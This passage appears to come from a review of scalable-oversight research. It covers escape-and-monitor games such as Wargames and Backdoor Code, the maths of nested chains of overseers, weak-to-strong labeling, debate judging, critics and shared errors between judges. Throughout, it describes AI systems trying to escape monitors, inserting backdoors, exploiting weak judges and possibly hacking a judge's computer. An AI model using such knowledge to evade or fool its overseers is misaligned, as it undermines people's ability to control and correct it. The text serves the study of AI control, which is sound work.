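Wargames was a story about a fictional company in which one model played an AI trying to escape and another played its monitor. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the events and decided after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. The slopes favored oversight, yet this game had the lowest success rate, 9.4%, so the overseer must have started far behind. Direct oversight without intermediate models was one of the options, so it could succeed no more than 9.4% of the time, which means the first overseer must trail the final model by almost 400 points in the game. The result is weak evidence about real escapes, partly because it depends on what the narrator tends to write.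 For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the stories as someone for the AI to manipulate.

The estimates for a 400-point gap are all extrapolated, because the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side reached a plateau.

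### Chains of overseers

Developers could avoid one large gap by taking several small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' individual chances of success to get the overall chance.

Suppose both lines have a slope of 1. Let $\Delta_g$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and $\Delta_d$ the gap between their ratings in the game. With $n$ equal steps, the chain's chance of success is:

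$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{\left(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n\right)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The term $\Delta_d-\Delta_g$ is the overseen model's lead when the two players have equal general ability. If it is negative, the game favors the overseer. Dividing by $n$ makes each step easier, but the exponent $-n$ means there are more chances to fail.

If the general gap is 500 and the game gap is 300, an overseer has a 200-point lead over a model of equal ability. The last column shows what would happen if specialized training gave every overseer in the chain another 200 points.

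| Steps | Success of each step | Success of the chain | With 200 extra points per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 3.0% | 28.6% |

Without specialization, a two-step chain works best, but its success rate is only about 3 points higher than that of direct oversight. With specialization, the best chain has three steps and succeeds about half the time. The last column is only an illustration, since the study tested prompted general models, not trained specialists.

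More steps help only if the game favors the overseer. If the overseen model has the advantage at equal ability, each step fails more than half the time, however small the gap, and a single step is best. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single step was best again because the overseen model's performance rose faster with capability than the overseer's, which gave it the advantage.

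Even the improved chain would be far too unreliable for a dangerous system. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with aviation and nuclear power, where US regulators want fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Repeated use makes the requirement stricter. If developers run a chain 100 times and any failure is permanent, each run must have a 99.3% chance of success for them to have about an even chance of keeping control throughout.

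### Can specialization add 200 points?

Training can add about 200 Elo points to an overseer's performance on a narrow task, which multiplies its odds of success by about 3.2. Kong and colleagues' training raised their proof checker's single-pass catch rate from 51.6% to 77.0%, multiplying the odds by 3.1, or a gain of 199 points. The checker also accepted more valid proofs afterwards, so the gain didn't come from becoming stricter. But the errors in these proofs weren't deliberate, and errors designed to get past the checker would be harder to catch.

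Specialized training can help much less when the task changes. With majority voting, Dekoninck and colleagues' training raised their 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 71.3% to 88.1% on competition proofs, but only from 72.4% to 77.0% on undergraduate proofs. If accuracy is treated as a win rate, these gains equal about 190 Elo points on competition proofs and 42 on undergraduate proofs. With a gain of 42 points per overseer, the best chain in the example would succeed about 24% of the time, not much more than the 18.4% without training.

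Every overseer in the chain needs the advantage. If only the first had 200 extra points, the best choice would be a single step, with a 36% success rate. A developer would therefore have to train a new specialist at every stage, on labeled outputs from a model that nobody yet trusts. Transluce's proposed overseer could avoid part of this problem because it learns from experiments on the model it oversees. The experiments can include fine-tuning that model or altering its activations, which would reveal things that its ordinary outputs don't. If this worked, the overseer's advantage would come partly from better information about the model, and developers could rebuild that advantage for each new model.

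### One scale of general ability

A gap of 400 points means little if ability isn't a single quantity. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of intelligence, because people may reward other qualities. The problem is greater for specialized verifiers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model can beat much more capable general models at picking preferred answers, so its general rating is a poor guide to how well it does that task. General models can't all be ranked on a single scale either. On AdvancedMathBench, better provers tended to be stricter checkers, so they look like better overseers if accepting a wrong proof is the more serious error, and worse ones if rejecting a correct proof is.

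Lean's proof checker is the extreme case, with no general ability to speak of and a near-perfect rating in its one game.

Developers need to know how the gap in a particular game changes as the overseen model improves. Nobody has measured this for specialized verifiers in these four games. Training might raise a verifier's scores at every level of general capability without making them rise faster as capability grows. A sufficiently capable opponent would then eventually overtake the verifier in a game like Backdoor Code, but perhaps never in a game where the opponent's score stays flat as its capability grows.

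### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the success rates to get 16.4%, as in the example, is correct only if the steps are independent. Without that assumption, three steps that each succeed 54.8% of the time could all succeed together anywhere from 0% to 54.8% of the time.

Shared errors make escalation less useful, but they can help in a chain of overseers, where every step has to succeed. If the overseers tend to fail on the same occasions, their successes also tend to coincide, which makes it more likely that every step succeeds.

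But a step may also succeed only partly. An overseer might approve a model with a small flaw, such as a habit of excusing a certain kind of cheating. That model would be a slightly worse overseer than its rating suggests, and it could approve a successor with a larger flaw. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they note that links between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

A different approach is to pool many weak overseers at one step. In Overman and Bayati's method, each overseer scores the actions that a stronger agent is considering, along with a safe default such as doing nothing. The further an action's scores are from those of the default, the larger its penalty. The agent takes the action with the highest value of $U-\lambda\Delta$, where $U$ is the agent's own score for the action, $\Delta$ is the total penalty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is. After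 each action, $\lambda$ changes according to whether the action did harm:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\ell-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 5%, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers restrained a deliberately misaligned stronger agent, and the rate of violations stayed close to $\alpha$.

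Specialized verifiers suit this design because no single overseer has to understand everything the agent does. One could check whether an edit stays within the task, and another could check whether it introduces a security hole. The guarantee doesn't depend on new cases resembling old ones, but someone has to find out afterwards whether each action did harm. If a backdoor goes unnoticed, the system records it as harmless and becomes less cautious.

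### Training against the overseer

In the four games, the models that tried to evade oversight were only prompted to do so and had not been trained to win. Engels and colleagues say that fine-tuning models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't fine-tune many of the models because they were proprietary.

Irving uses the board game Go to explain why this matters. A Go program that trains only against a fixed, weak opponent learns moves that exploit that opponent, and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a strong amateur, noticed a milder version of this in his own play after too many games against beginners. The models that exploited small judges failed similarly.

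Elo ratings can represent this as points the overseen model gains during training. If training against each specialized overseer gave the overseen model 200 points, the best chain in the example would fall from about 50% back to 18.4%. A fixed 200-point advantage therefore helps much less in training than in monitoring a model that never learns from the overseer's verdicts. Prover–verifier games address this by retraining the verifier each round, but only where developers know the right answers.

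Sufficiently capable models might also win by breaking the rules of the games. A debater that plans how to win could try to hack the computer that runs the judge, and a rating based only on arguments wouldn't reflect that.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), prepared for the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning a superintelligence is more or less beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight at length.

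Yudkowsky's essay *Cat-Belling Problems*, mainly drafted in 2021 and published in 2026, explains why he seems uninterested when people describe clever plans for aligning superintelligence. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but none of them can put it on. Weak judges raise a similar worry, because it's much easier to say what a reliable judge would make possible than to show how to build one that stays reliable against a far more capable model.

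Although Irving disagrees, he says in the 80,000 Hours interview that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. He expects a sudden change once models pass human level, because people will no longer be able to tell whether the models' work is good. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from below that level. Current models also lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours, so experiments with these models can't show how a long debate between much stronger ones would go.

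Irving is more hopeful about finding the obstacles in advance. Obfuscated arguments turned up in experiments with people, and researchers could then describe the problem mathematically. Resolution, the research organization he co-founded, wants to do the same for other obstacles and show, in simple settings, which training methods fail and which succeed. Irving also thinks a model might stay well behaved as it gets stronger if it starts out good enough to help supervise its own training. But the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and companies in a race may be unwilling to use them. He and Yudkowsky seem closer on that point than their opening exchange suggests, because both see human institutions as part of the problem.

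Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the amplification and debate proposals, thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach on its own has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. People and weaker models would then have to judge alignment research done by much stronger models, and current models already struggle to tell which safety proposals experts prefer.

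## What have experiments with weak overseers of stronger models found?

A weaker model can help oversee a stronger one, but how much it helps depends on the task it is given. Small specialists have done well at labeling training data for larger models, except when the labels were human preferences. Weaker general models usually gain little from judging a debate, unless the debaters have information the judges lack. Criticism from weaker general models can improve a stronger model's answers. A model of similar size can sometimes detect another model's errors, but not errors it would make itself.

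### Labeling training data

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for people who have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Their experiments at OpenAI had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for one task.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, which it does with some mistakes.
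3. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

They then measured how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

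| Task | Gap recovered | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence bonus |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the student wasn't much larger | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the answers' text |

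The confidence bonus rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues also had each model label data for a slightly larger one, much like the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues analyzed. This improved results in chess but made little difference on language tasks and none on preferences.

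The poor result on preferences matters most for oversight, because reward models predict preferences. Burns and colleagues leave the cause open, but one possibility they tested is that the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell within the first pass through the training data. But stopping at the peak recovered only about 5 more percentage points of the gap, and finding the peak requires correct labels.

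The other possibility is that large models lack a clear internal representation of what ChatGPT's raters prefer, though they probably have one of whether a review is positive. To test this, the team first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. That recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, so the lack of a clear representation seems to be at least part of the explanation. Even with both changes, the student recovered only 30–40% of the gap. The team didn't train a language model against any of the resulting reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stay accurate during such training.

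EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several methods in a follow-up, and only a version of the confidence bonus showed possible signs of helping consistently.

A 2025 rerun helps explain why the method works. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. These are the average accuracies:

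| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor, trained on correct labels | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student recovered about 46% of the gap. But the "weak" supervisor was more accurate at the task than the untrained student, despite being less than half its size. It was weaker only in general ability, so this is a test of small specialists supervising larger generalists.

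Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's. This pattern still held, but was much weaker, after Goel and colleagues accounted for differences in accuracy. The student trained on the supervisor's labels also correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong. This suggests that it had picked up some knowledge the larger model lacked.

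The main results in both papers come from supervisors trained for the task. These results don't include a comparison with untrained supervisors of the same size, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

### Judging a debate

The debate experiments mostly used general-purpose models as judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, none of them trained to judge debates.

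Debate led to more accurate verdicts than *consultancy*, where one model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a better comparison is with the judge answering alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than alone. But judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

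Debate helped much less when nobody had extra information. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse than when they answered alone. Debate therefore seems better at giving a weak judge information than at making up for its weaker reasoning.

In another version, the stronger model defended the answer it believed. Judges who heard only that model tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning judges on debates, which would make them specialists, would help, but they didn't try it.

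Newer general judges haven't clearly done better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. These are some judges' accuracies before and after reading a debate:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
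| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

*Statistically significant change.

People were far less accurate after the debate than the commercial models were before it, though the paper's title makes people sound like the better judges. With roughly 90 people in this condition, 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. People also had more room to improve, because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

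When prompts gave the models false beliefs in half the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o also improved clearly, from 50.3% to 60.1% and from 53.8% to 60.9% respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. These results suggest that some AI judges can correct themselves through debate, but the result for Gemma 3 4B shows that a debate can make a small general judge much worse.

### When people know the model is usually right

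Human overseers have a further problem if they see the model's answer and know that it's usually correct. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants answered alone, talked to a GPT-3.5 model and then answered again. The model's answer was right on three of the four questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

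Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but simply accepting the model's answers would have given them 75%. To beat that strategy, an overseer has to catch enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones it rejects. Suppose the model is right a share $a$ of the time, and the overseer has catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$. Its verdicts are more accurate than accepting everything only if:

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

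To be more accurate than accepting every output, an overseer of a model that is right 75% of the time must have a catch rate more than 3 times its false-alarm rate. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 19 times as high. The same condition applies to specialists. Kong and colleagues' finished proof checker caught 85% of invalid proofs and rejected about 21% of valid ones, so it beats accepting everything only while fewer than about 80% of the proofs are valid. Accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, since missing a dangerous output can do far more harm than a false alarm. But when a model improves, an overseer that used to be useful can become less accurate than accepting everything.

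Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading them made these participants more accurate when the model was wrong, as debate did for the AI judges in the 2024 experiments. But it didn't clearly raise their overall accuracy, and the probabilities they gave matched the outcomes less well.

In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and research guidance from GPT-4 gave no overall advantage.

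Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people assisted by a model did better than either the model alone or unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Some participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseer does.

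Training examples can bias a verifier even though nobody tells it that the model is usually right. Training on mostly flawed examples made Kong and colleagues' checker too strict, and training on mostly correct ones could plausibly make a verifier too lenient.

### Criticizing instead of judging

A critic can point out a missing condition or a doubtful step without knowing the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker general model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The table shows accuracy with one attempt, followed by the share of questions on which at least one of 16 attempts was right:

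| Strong model / critic | Test | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B / Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Graduate-level science | 50.5%, 83.8% | 52.0%, 90.4% |
| Phi-4 14B / Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Following instructions | 61.6%, 77.8% | 72.1%, 90.8% |
| Qwen3 8B / Qwen3 1.7B | Competition math | 71.7%, 86.7% | 75.0%, 90.0% |

The math result is encouraging because the 1.7-billion-parameter critic solves only 40% of the problems itself. But there were only 60 problems, so the gain with one attempt is just two extra solutions. With 16 attempts, a verifier would still have to pick out the right answer.

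Some of the improvement probably comes from giving the strong model a second try. To test the effect of bad criticism, the researchers reused critiques that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, where they could find any. With these critiques, the 16-attempt score kept most of its gain on the instruction test (88.0%) but lost all of it on the science test (83.3%). The researchers don't report how well the strong model does when it revises without a critique, which would separate the effect of the second try from the effect of the critique.

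They then trained strong models to do without the critic. For each question $x$, the model writes eight answers and the weak model criticizes each one. A critique $f$ is kept only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The model then trains on its original answer $y$, without seeing the critique, to match the probabilities it would give each token if it had seen it. The loss for one answer is:

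$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. After each update, the model writes new answers and gets new critiques.

Phi-4's accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Qwen3-4B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

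Jin and colleagues argue that criticism is a more practical form of weak supervision than labels. But they don't report training the same models on the weak models' labels, so any gain over labeling is unmeasured. The method also uses correct answers to select the critiques. A developer who has those answers could instead reward the model directly for matching them. Without them, the developer would need another way to recognize good criticism.

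None of the critics specialized in criticism. The one used to train Phi-4 had extra training on 2,500 examples of following instructions, but not on finding faults in answers.

### Disagreement as a warning

An overseer may not need to give a verdict at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read an answer and measure how improbable that model considers each token. If it gives the $T$ tokens of the answer probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the "surprise" is:

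$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If the second model gives an answer's three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the answer scores about 1.3. If the last probability is only 0.02, the score is 4.1, which suggests a mistake. The method needs no labels or training, and the second model doesn't have to write anything. The same reading also measures uncertainty, based on how widely the second model spreads its probabilities at each token.

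All the models were general-purpose and had 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average of the individual AUROC results for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points. The same-size pairs come from different model families.

| Signal | Second model | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA (short answers, with a source text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Same size | 0.78 | 0.65 |
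| Surprise | Larger | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty | Same size | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Uncertainty | Larger | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that a second model from a different family is enough on MMLU, but that a stronger one helps on TriviaQA. The surprise signal worked about equally well on MMLU regardless of the accuracy gap, but worked better on TriviaQA when the gap was larger. With the uncertainty signal, however, same-size models did better than larger ones, including on TriviaQA. The same-size pairs were also checking more capable models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second model's size.

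Even in the table's same-size MMLU pairs, the second model was 5 to 16 points more accurate than the first. In the one MMLU pair with equal accuracy, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, surprise had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for Mistral's own uncertainty. In a TriviaQA pair whose accuracies differed by one point, the AUROC for surprise was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The experiments included no second model that was less accurate than the first, so they provide little evidence about weaker overseers.

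Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked barely better than chance on MMLU. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked better than measuring surprise, especially on grade-school math (0.90 against 0.62). However, writing an answer takes more compute than reading one.

### Shared errors

Disagreement can't reveal an error that both models make. Simply counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of this risk, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

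$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If there are four options and each model gives the right answer an average probability of 80%, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If observed agreement is 80%, $\kappa$ is about 0.42.

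The researchers then had nine general judges, without an answer key, mark many models' answers to difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. Every judge still showed the preference after the researchers accounted for accuracy, though it was usually weaker in larger judges.

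A large judge from the same family as the overseen model is likely to overrate it, partly because the judge accepts mistakes it would make itself. Choosing a judge from another developer may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar errors. They used multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before, but Rao and Callison-Burch found shared rating errors in more recent models, which is consistent with this trend.

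Combining judges also works better when they differ. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges drawn from five models gained 6 points by discussing their verdicts, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lost 3 points, which could be chance. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the panels of copies, but did the opposite in the mixed panels. The mixed panels also had varied personas in their prompts, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

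All these judges were general models. Training on separate labels could lead a specialist to make different errors from the model it oversees, and the labeling experiments suggest that such differences help. But many specialists start from the same general models that developers want to oversee, and these experiments didn't measure how much of the similarity remains after specialized training.

An overseer from a different model family isn't always better. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can be worse for training when its base model differs from that of the model being trained. A developer might therefore train a model with a reward model from its own family, then check the result with a judge from another family.
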